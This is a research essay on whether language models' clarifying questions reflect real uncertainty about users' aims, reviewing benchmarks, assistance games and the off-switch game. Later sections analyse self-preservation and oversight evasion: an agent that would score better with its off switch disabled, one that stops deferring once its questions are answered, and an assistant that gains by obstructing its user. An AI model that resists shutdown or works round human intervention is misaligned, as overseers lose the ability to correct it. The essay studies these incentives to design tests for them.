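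Pu and colleagues also replaced details with vague phrases, such as "a specific shade of blue" for "sky blue", which leaves out nearly the same information as deleting the detail. Comparing ask rates for vague phrases and deletions could serve as the opposite test, with different wording and similar ambiguity, but Pu and colleagues did not make that comparison. Agents without access to a user succeeded on fewer of the vague instructions (19.2%) than of those with details deleted (29.6%). Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, while deletion makes the gap easier to notice.

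One experiment tested whether a model's questions change when its prompt says how much they burden the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on the same 100 shortened instructions, three times each, with different notes about the user in its prompt. The last column shows how much more of each task the model completed when it could ask questions.

| What the note says about the user | Questions in 300 trials | Gain from asking (points) |
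|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, should not be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 |

The instructions were the same throughout, so their ambiguity and wording can't explain why the agent asked more than twice as many questions in the first row as in the last. Ambiguity also affected how many questions it asked. The agent averaged 0.99 questions per trial on critical tasks with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy user, with the other combinations in between.

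The agent asked 30% fewer questions with no note than with the waiting user and lost only 9% of the gain, so the questions it dropped were probably mostly of little use. It asked 33% fewer with the busy user than with no note and lost 28% of the gain, which is close to what it would lose by dropping questions at random.

However, the notes also include instructions on when to ask. The one about the waiting user ends with "Do not guess", and the one about the busy user limits interruptions to cases where the agent would otherwise make a factual error. An agent could follow these instructions without comparing the value of an answer with the user's time. A stricter test would give only the burden of asking, such as an hour's wait for each reply, and let the agent decide when to ask. The agent should then drop the least valuable questions first and still ask when a mistake would be serious.

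### Ambiguity relative to a model

All these tests need a way to decide which requests are ambiguous. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a request is ambiguous can depend on the model. They use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. Annotators who know both films will mark the question as ambiguous. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has one answer to give, so it isn't failing to express uncertainty when it gives that answer without asking which film the user means.

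Tang and colleagues define a question's "world ambiguity" as the number of correct answers it allows, and its "model ambiguity" as the number of those answers that a particular model can give. A question is ambiguous for a model if the model can give at least two of them. Larger models could give more of the answers, but even the strongest one they tested could give far fewer than the annotators had listed.

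Their method for estimating model ambiguity, CircleClar, checks whether a model can go from an answer to a reading and back:

1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question several times, and a program combines the lists.
2. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only this answer fits, for instance by adding "in the 1967 animated film".
3. The model answers the rewritten question several times.
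4. The program keeps the original answer if the model reliably gives it again.

The model should say it doesn't know if no answers remain, answer if one remains, and ask if several remain. The estimates are still rough. On 100 carefully checked questions, CircleClar found exactly the right set of answers 54% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 35% of the time for GPT-5.5. The check also can't catch an error the model repeats consistently.

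Model ambiguity differs from intent uncertainty. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model recognises but can't answer. A model might know that there are two films but not who voiced the snake in the older one. It would then be unsure which film the user means, although CircleClar would count only one answer. The measure also doesn't account for how likely each reading is. If 97% of users mean the 2016 film, a model that knows both would usually do better to answer than to ask.

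Which readings to count therefore depends on what a test is for.

| What the test should show | Readings to count |
|---|---|
| Whether the model asks when users need it to | All the readings users might intend, including ones the model doesn't know |
| Whether the model's questions follow its intent uncertainty | The readings the model itself considers plausible, weighted by their probability |
| Whether asking would help the model answer correctly | The readings for which the model knows the answer |

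In the shopping game, the model receives every candidate in its prompt, so annotators and the model have the same possibilities to consider. That makes it a good setting for testing intent uncertainty, despite the problem with the list. The colour grids also show the model every option, but a person and a model can disagree about whether a square counts as grey, so the right comparison there is with the model's own probabilities rather than with how similar the grids look to people.

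For trivia questions, annotators' ambiguity labels help measure whether a model serves users well. They are weaker evidence of whether it suppresses doubt, because the model may know only one of the readings and so have no doubt to suppress. The label bonus in CIGAsk has the same limitation, since it rewards clarifying questions wherever annotators saw ambiguity.

Pu and colleagues define ambiguity by what agents do, which varies between models. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the code-repair tasks in the outcome-critical group, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. Across all the code-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and Sonnet in 11%. Some of that difference may be reasonable if Sonnet could infer more of the missing details. To test whether an agent's questions depend on its own uncertainty, researchers would have to classify the instructions separately for each agent.

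Because the ambiguity depends on what the model knows, a researcher could also vary it while holding both the request and its context steady. They could take a model that knows only the 2016 film, train one copy on facts about the 1967 film and train another on unrelated facts. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" would then have two answers for the first copy and one for the second. If the prompt allowed both copies to ask and only the first asked which film the user meant, neither the wording nor the prompt could explain the difference. Neither copy's new training data could include clarifying questions, because otherwise the first copy might have learned to ask when the film came up.

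## Whether the answer changes what the model does

Suppose the copy that knows both films asks which one the user means. If it asked because it was unsure, it should name Sterling Holloway when the user replies "the 1967 film" and Scarlett Johansson when the user replies "the 2016 film". If neither reply changes its answer, the question had no value under the value-of-information rule.

### One question, two replies

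A direct test of this takes four steps:

1. Let the model respond to an ambiguous request until it asks a clarifying question, and save the conversation.
2. Continue one copy of the conversation with a reply that picks one reading, and another copy with a reply that picks a different reading.
3. Run each copy several times and check whether the final response fits the reply.
4. Have the model answer the original request without asking, to see what it would have done anyway.

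Most benchmarks give each request a single hidden intent, so they can fail to detect a model that ignores the replies to its questions. If such a model always acts on its default interpretation, and that interpretation is correct in 60% of test items, it scores 60% after asking. If each item were tested twice, with replies that indicated different intents, the model would never get both versions right.

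Passing the test is only weak evidence of doubt, because a model that asks "Which film?" out of habit can still understand the reply. Failing it is stronger evidence against doubt, provided the model answers correctly when the opening request names the film. Otherwise, the model may not know who voiced the snake.

No published study seems to have run exactly this test. Zhang, Knox and Choi came close by sending each question to several simulated users who wanted different answers. But their F1 scores also depend on what the model knows, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the reply. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a system in which a model asks, a simulated user replies and the model answers again. In some of its failures, the simulated replies and the answers all converged on one interpretation. An experimenter who writes the two replies in advance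 can at least make sure they differ.

### Coding tasks with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents benefit from replies to their questions. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user they could question. The simulated user had the full issue and knew which files needed changing.

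In a separate experiment, the agents received either the full issue or the summary, with one of three prompts about asking clarifying questions. The table gives the selectivity gap under each prompt, calculated from the published error rates. The last column comes from the main experiment, where the prompt made agents ask.

| Model | Gap when told it may ask (points) | Gap when told to check that all is clear (points) | Gap when told that asking is critical (points) | Success with questions, as a share of success with the full issue (%) |
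|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48 | 48 | 79 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 67 | 54 | up to 80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 8 | 28 | up to 80 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 39 | 9 | 2 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3 | −4 | 1 | 54 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts, while Llama 3.1 asked about more than 90% of both full issues and summaries under the two stronger prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at telling them apart, asking about 82% of summaries and 3% of full issues when told that asking was critical. But the summaries were much less detailed than the full issues, so a model could ask about them far more often just by reacting to the missing code and error messages, without considering what the user wanted.

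The last column shows success with questions as a percentage of success on full issues, not the share of lost success that the questions restored. If an agent solves 50% of full issues, 25% of summaries, and 40% of summaries when it can ask, it reaches 80% of its full success but regains only 60% of what it lost. A follow-up by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) allows a rough estimate of the restored share. They kept the coding agent fixed and varied only the model that wrote the questions. Removing details cut the agent's success from 43.8% to 23.7%, and questions from a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model raised it to 36.8%, restoring about two thirds of the loss, though the samples differ slightly. GPT-5's questions worked about as well, but it asked 5.1 per issue, compared with 3.0 for the trained model.

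Better results after asking are poor evidence that a model was uncertain, because answers to scripted questions can apparently help too. Claude Haiku 3.5 rarely asked questions unless the prompt required it, and then it used the same three-question template for every issue. Yet it recovered about as large a share of its success rate on fully specified issues as Sonnet 3.5 did, even though Sonnet adapted its questions to each issue.

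Qwen 3 Coder may have had the opposite problem. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues found that it sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code until it found the same files itself. It solved 52% of the issues where it got the file locations and 55% of the others. That difference is only about three issues, and an agent can have good reason to check what a user says. The two-replies test would show that the agent isn't using the reply if the user named a different file in each copy and the agent started its search in the same place both times.

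### Finding out what the user wants

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) separates working out what the user wants from doing the task. A simulated user has one target in mind, such as a particular toy excavator, and may start with a request as vague as "I need something to keep him busy." The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when to start the task. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidates that include the target. A random choice would be right about 7% of the time.

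When the opening request was vague, 14 models on average put the target first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of computer tasks such as coding. People who took the assistant's role reached 48%, but the human study covered only five products and used more concrete requests. On the same products and requests, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%.

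With 50 human sessions, people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance, though their lead over the median model probably isn't. The results also depend heavily on the product. People found the right antacid in 67% of sessions, and GLM-5.1 was the only model to score above 20%. For dog treats, people again scored 67%, but most models scored over 80%. On the much larger set of vague shopping requests, Qwen3.5-35B was right 54% of the time, so people's 48% is not a general standard that models have yet to reach.

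Dai and colleagues found that some models act too early. GPT-5.4 started the task after an average of one to two and a half turns in all three domains, while the small Qwen3.5-9B took between six and nine. Each model's timing changed little from one domain to another, which suggests a habit more than a response to doubt. However, a model with a steady average could still vary its timing from request to request. Dai and colleagues set reasoning to its lowest level, which may have reduced the number of questions, as it did for one of Tao and colleagues' search agents.

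The models also asked weak questions. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the conversations that people had conducted, the median score rose from 25% to 49.5%, and eight models chose better than the people who had asked the questions. The experiment changed what the user had said but kept the models and products the same, so the large improvement shows that the main problem on these five products was getting useful replies rather than interpreting them.

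Further training helped somewhat. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping tasks, with a reward for ranking the target highly and a small penalty for each turn.

| | Before training | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product (%) | 15.2 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| Wrong and confident (%) | 53.0 | 30.9 | 18.8 |
| Wrong and unsure (%) | 32.0 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
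| Turns before starting the task | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

The largest change was a drop in the model's confidence in its wrong choices. But it also started the task about a turn earlier, so it often stopped asking questions while its confidence was still low. Stopping then can be sensible if each turn carries a penalty and the model's expected gain from another question is small. On the five products from the human study, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 27.5%, almost the same as the untrained model's 26.6%.

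### Guesses that outlast the missing facts

A model that guesses can still use the user's next message to correct itself. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

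Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. When the pieces were listed in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the pieces contained the necessary information. Laban and colleagues trace the drop partly to models answering too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions, and relying on their earlier attempts after the user has supplied the facts.

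An attempted fix supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the details spread over several messages. Adding a last message that repeated every detail raised the score to 76.6. The model then had everything it needed in one message, as it did in the list version, where it scored 90.9. The main difference was that the repeated details followed an earlier conversation, which included the model's own attempts.

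Scores for the same instruction also differed by about 50 points between the best and worst runs. Two final responses can therefore differ even when the user's reply is the same, so the two-replies test needs repeated runs.

Newer models still show the effect. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the drop persists when the system retrieves documents to help it answer.

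Li, Li and colleagues then replayed the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." Across five models, this raised scores by an average of 22 points on tasks that required calling software tools, but lowered them by an average of 13 points on coding, where the earlier drafts were probably useful. The average gain over all six kinds of task was only 2.7 points. A similar replay could carry out the two-replies test by keeping the model's question and changing the user's reply.

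These findings leave open whether the models were unsure when they guessed. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model can confuse its own assumptions with the user's requirements. It may have been unsure which reading was right, picked one, and later treated that guess as something the user had said. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that models get lost because they fail to align with the user's intent, not because they lack the underlying capability.

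### Asking too little, asking the wrong thing and ignoring the reply

A model can fail to clarify a request in three ways, and they have different implications for whether its questions come from doubt.

Recent agents often ask too little. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models worked on tasks where they should have asked before changing anything, but made a change first in 39% of runs. *Ambig-DS* (2026) removed the objective from data-science tasks. Depending on the model, 16% to 62% of runs ended with the agent silently pursuing a plausible but unintended goal or submitting something empty, such as the same prediction for every case.

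This failure to ask counts against the claim that a model asks whenever it is unsure, but its questions, when it does ask, may still reflect uncertainty. The model may stay silent because it is overconfident or because it learned in training that questions score badly.

Models often ask the wrong thing just because they lack skill at asking. *ClarEval* (2026) describes coding agents that notice a problem but ask only "Can you provide more details?" A person can also sense that a request is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Unreliable doubt can still lead to well-aimed questions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three models asked more often when the beliefs they reported were more spread out, and almost all their questions named the piece that the user's instruction left unclear. Yet the spread of their beliefs predicted their mistakes only slightly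 better than chance.

Some wrong questions are evidence against the model asking because it is uncertain. This is the case when a model regularly asks for details the user has already given, or asks the same questions whatever the request, as Haiku does.

Ignoring the user's reply looks like the most damaging failure, but studies often don't separate it from the others. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two small models on PACIFIC, the financial dataset that CIGAsk also used. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous requests. Afterwards, Llama 3 asked a clarifying question for 68% of them and Qwen2.5 for 71%, but only 28% and 18% of those conversations, respectively, ended with a correct answer. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is answering after the user has clarified.

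However, the simulated user replied "irrelevant" whenever the model's question didn't match the one in the dataset. If half of Llama's questions didn't match, its accuracy after a real reply could have been as high as 56%. CIGAsk's answers after asking a question scored 76.8 on the same dataset, though by a more lenient measure that gives credit for shared words.

The reply can also be wrong. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked most often on information-finding tasks, at rates of 23.0% and 11.8%. After asking about a requirement the user had left out, agents met it in only 10 of 33 cases on these tasks. With the original request, agents met the same requirements 61% of the time.

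This could mean that the agents ignored the replies or that the replies misled them. Of the simulated users' replies, 78% added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four users named 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so an agent that followed their replies would fail. A test of whether a model uses a reply should therefore compare the model's action with what the user said, not with the hidden goal.

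The clearest evidence against doubt would be a model that gets a clear reply to its question and then does what it would have done without asking, even though it handles the same detail correctly in an opening request. GPT-4o came close in FinInteract, where it often asked for the period again after the user had replied. This could also be the failure that Laban and colleagues describe, where a model loses track of information spread over several messages. An experimenter could check by putting the request and the reply in one message in a new conversation. If the model then acts on the detail, it can use the information but lost track of it in the original conversation, and its question may still have come from doubt.

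## From questions about a request to uncertainty about the user's aims

Suppose a model passes every test described so far. It asks which jacket the customer means only when the shop has several, asks less often when questions are a burden, and acts on the reply. It is tempting to conclude that the model is uncertain about what people want. Written out, the argument is:

1. An agent that is uncertain about the human's objective asks when the answer is worth more than the question costs.
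2. This model asks in that pattern.
3. So this model is uncertain about the human's objective.

The first premise is the value-of-information rule, which holds for any agent that chooses well and can ask. Experiments would have to settle the second. But even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as a fever doesn't show that someone has flu. The argument needs a stronger first premise, that *only* an agent uncertain about the human's objective asks in this pattern, and that premise is false.

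### An agent with a fixed aim also asks

An agent whose only aim is a high score on a test of financial questions might get the CIGAsk query about an operating loss carryforward, which could mean the figure for 2018 or 2019. With the shopping game's payoffs, it does best to ask whenever its probability for the more likely year is below 0.95. An agent that cared only about giving this user the right figure, and valued the outcomes on the same scale, would have the same threshold, so both would ask the same question at the same moment and use the reply in the same way.

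The first agent's question does come from uncertainty, but the agent has no doubt that a high score is worth pursuing. Showing that uncertainty drives a model's questions is therefore not enough to show that the model is uncertain about the user's aims. BACE is a working example of such an agent. It learned to ask while more than one candidate remained, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that gaining information was neither its objective nor its reward. It was rewarded for questions only through the scores of the answers they led to.

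Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is, so it would have an excellent reason to ask. A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, makes the general point that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn what humans want, because the knowledge is useful to it.

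### Doubt about a detail, a purpose and a standard

"Uncertain about what the user wants" can therefore mean at least three things.

| What the model doubts | In the financial example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A detail | Which year does the user mean? | "2019" |
| The user's purpose | Is the figure for valuing the company or for planning its taxes? | An account of what the user is trying to do |
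| Its own standard of success | Should matching the reference answer count as success at all? | Evidence that people object to results that score well |

A user's purpose can change the right answer even when the request seems fully specified. For example, someone who asks for the total carryforward for a given year may need only the part that hasn't expired if they are planning taxes.

CIGAsk and the shopping game hide a detail and reward the model for recovering it, which can teach the model to be uncertain about details. But STaR-GATE pairs each request with users who have different biographies, and CollabLLM hides the document the user has in mind. Rewards like these can teach uncertainty about the user's purpose, if the same opening request needs different responses for different users.

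None of these training methods rewards a model for doubting its standard of success, because training treats whatever the reward measures as success. Even if a model noticed that overlap with one target article is a poor test of good writing, training would still push it to increase that overlap. Human ratings have the same limitation, since training rewards a confident mistake if raters prefer it.

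A trained model could still have doubts of this sort. It was trained on a great deal of human writing in which people question their instructions, and training doesn't guarantee that a model adopts the reward as its aim. Developers can also include examples in which an assistant stops to check whether a task should go ahead. Those examples teach the behaviour, but they don't establish what produces it.

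### The off-switch game

Doubt about the standard matters most when a person wants to stop the machine. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that is considering an action. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the value of the action to the human, with 0 for switching off. The robot's payoff is the same U, but it has only a probability distribution over U. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

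Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average under the robot's belief. The first term is the payoff from waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching itself off. The robot should wait when Δ is positive.

Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to U = +10 and 20% to U = −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A human who knows U and never errs will allow the action only if U = +10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Δ is therefore 8 − 4 = 4, which equals the 20% chance of harm multiplied by the 20 points of harm avoided.

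Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's belief includes both good and bad outcomes. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

The robot's doubt matters more because real people make mistakes. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and varies the robot's belief. The human now chooses wrongly a fixed share of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

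| Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time | Waiting pays while the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | Never pays |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 33% |

A robot that is certain its action is good has no reason to wait for a human's decision, and waiting makes the expected outcome worse if the human might make a mistake. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. With a competent adult, the same certainty would be dangerous if misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, in which a robot facing an imperfectly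 rational human keeps its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

Too much doubt can make a robot less useful, because one that can't tell good actions from bad ones defers constantly and gets little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes this trade-off.

### Why doubt about the year isn't enough

In the off-switch game, the robot tries to maximize U, the value of its action to the human, but is unsure what U is. The human's choice of whether to switch it off is evidence about U. An agent that wants a high test score gets no such evidence. Once the user has said "2019", it expects a score close to 1. If the user then reaches for the switch, perhaps because the figure is about to go into a misleading report, this has no bearing on whether the figure matches the reference answer. A 5% chance of being switched off lowers the expected score from about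 1 to about 0.95, so the agent would do better with the switch disabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about their game, that waiting for the human is never better than the best alternative if the human's choice doesn't depend on U.

Until the user specifies which year they mean, the agent has a limited reason to accept interruption, because the user may be stopping it from reporting the wrong figure. That reason disappears once the user answers the agent's question about the year.

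Clarifying questions are a mixed sign for safety. In the basic game, the robot learns about U only from the human's choice at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Clarifying questions are one such source. If the answers lower the robot's estimate of the probability of harm from 20% to 2%, the rate of human error at which it stops waiting for the human falls from 33% to 4%.

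This is appropriate if the new belief is accurate. But if the robot misread the answers, or its original list of possible aims left out the true one, the questions have made it confident in the wrong aim and less willing to let anyone intervene. Researchers at MIRI, an AI safety organisation, raised an objection of this kind to the assistance-game approach under the name "fully updated deference", the subject of Astral Codex Ten's article.

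### Assistance games in practice

In an assistance game, the machine is unsure of the human's objective, so these games are the obvious place to look for training that would support the original inference. Rohin Shah, who led a 2020 paper on their benefits, contrasted them in an interview with the podcast TalkRL with systems that use one module to estimate what people want and another to act on the estimate. In an assistance game, he explained, a single agent does both, so it can plan actions to learn about the objective, including asking questions.

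In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A system with separate modules can't form this plan, because its acting module has no way to ask. Shah adds that an assistive robot can ask only the questions that matter for its plans.

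These predictions about timing and relevance are useful, but we can't infer the agent's standard of success from them. A robot that only wanted Alice to give the pie five stars would make the same crust and ask the same question. Shah also separates how developers train a system from how it then behaves. He thinks learning from human feedback could produce a system that acts as if it were in an assistance game, or one that doesn't, so we can't infer the standard from the name of the training method either.

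Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AI assistant on an assistance game in which it helps a person build a house in Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point and doing so incorrectly loses 1, whether the person or the assistant does it. PPO, the standard algorithm, produced assistants that built at most 7% of the house. Acting on a poor guess usually lost points, so the assistants learned to do very little.

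AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. One output of its neural network gives a probability for each type of block at each location, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program uses both to compare possible actions. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

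The agent here can't send messages, so it can't ask clarifying questions, but a researcher can read its uncertainty directly from its estimate of the person's goal. An agent can therefore be uncertain about a person's goal without asking about it.

The assistant's uncertainty is also narrower than "uncertain about human aims" suggests. It doesn't know which house the person wants, but it is certain that success means matching a house. The same is true of assistance games in general. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), both players receive a reward from one fixed function, and the assistant is unsure only of a preference drawn from a given set. If that set contains only pie fillings, the agent can be unsure which filling Alice wants, but it can't doubt that she wants a pie unless developers add "no pie" to the set.

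An assistant's behavior depends on its reward as much as on its uncertainty about the user's aims. To improve training with PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. The change in reward would create this incentive even though the assistant would be just as unsure about the house as before.

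Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to extend the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages, the hidden goals would be written task descriptions, and a second model would act as judge. They expect a model trained this way to ask clarifying questions. CollabLLM's training is already broadly similar to this plan. In both cases, the range of hidden goals limits what the model can learn to be uncertain about.

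### How much each observation should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh evidence that falls short of proof:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if asking is uncertainty-driven) / P(observation if asking is cue-driven)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the odds that uncertainty drives a model's questions start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The model asks "Which jacket?" in a shop with five jackets. If this question is 90% likely whether or not uncertainty drives it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3, however many questions of the same kind the model asks.

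The customer then types the same words in a shop with one jacket, and the model answers without asking. If a model that asks because it is uncertain would do this 80% of the time, and one that asks in response to cues would do it 20% of the time, this result multiplies the odds that uncertainty drives the asking by four, from 1:3 to 4:3 (57%). A second result of the same strength raises them to 16:3 (84%), but only if it is independent of the first. If a model could pass both tests by counting the items in a list, the second pass adds little.

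To assess whether the model is uncertain about the user's aims, we have to divide the 25%. Suppose we assign 20% to the possibility that the model is uncertain about details but has a fixed standard of success, and 5% to the possibility that it is also uncertain about that standard.

| Evidence so far | Cue-driven (%) | Doubts details, fixed standard (%) | Also doubts its standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
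| None | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| One result with a ratio of 4 | 43 | 46 | 11 |
| Two such results | 16 | 67 | 17 |
| Any number of such results | near 0 | near 80 | near 20 |

The last column rises at first because the evidence counts against cue-driven asking. But both kinds of doubt predict the jacket results equally well, so the ratio between them stays at 4 to 1 and the column can't rise above 20%. Only an observation that is more likely under doubt about the standard than under the other kind of doubt could raise it further.

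### Perhaps the behaviour is all there is to uncertainty

A defender of the inference can argue that we need not look for anything behind the behaviour. We accept that a friend is unsure which restaurant we meant without looking for a probability distribution in their brain. If a system asks when a request leaves something open, stops asking when the request is settled, and takes more care when mistakes are serious, across enough varied cases, then perhaps that is what having uncertainty means. On this functional account, a state counts as uncertainty because of what causes it and what it does, and the system needs no explicit list of possibilities.

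There is some support for this in trained agents. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant shared a reward with a partner who knew which objects to collect. It learned to move into the partner's view, which worked as a question, and the partner stepped closer only if the object was worth collecting. Nobody had scripted this exchange. AssistanceZero also performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search at test time and let the network choose actions directly. The agent no longer ran an explicit calculation over possible goals, yet it was as helpful as before. (The estimate may still have influenced it, because the same network produces both the prediction and the action.)

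The reply is a strong answer to the worry that a model only follows cues. If cues led the model to the right decision with lists, pictures, hints from earlier messages and unfamiliar wording, it would be hard to say what an estimate of the user's intent could add.

But the reply works only if the data include enough cases that simpler rules get wrong. If a cue-based rule fails in 5% of cases, a tester needs 59 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in 1%, the tester needs 299. Thousands of shopping episodes won't help if none of them has both a long list and an obvious referent, since BACE's rule would pass them all.

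The same state should also have several effects. An unsure model should be more likely to ask and, when it can't ask, more likely to choose a reversible step or state an assumption. These tendencies should increase and decrease together. Current evidence for this is weak. The three models in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* asked more when they reported more doubt, but they expressed doubt in any other form less than 1% of the time.

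The functional account supports attributing to a model only the kind of uncertainty that its behaviour has tracked. If a model has hesitated when it should across thousands of requests about jackets and years, we can describe it as uncertain about which jacket or year the user means. Before describing it as uncertain about whether its standard of success is right, we would need to test it in cases where a response can score highly without doing what the user wants.

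The off-switch game suggests such a test. A coding agent has a fully specified request and is about to pass every automated check when it is stopped, either by a user who has read the code or by a timer that the agent knows is random. In both cases, the agent is then allowed to continue. An agent that doubts its standard should resume after the timer, but after the user's stop it should first find out what was wrong. It should also give less weight to a stop from someone who hasn't seen the code, just as the robot in the game defers less to a human who often errs. A model that has only learned to halt whenever anyone presses stop may be safer to use, but it would respond the same way whether or not the user had read the code, so its halting would be little evidence of doubt.
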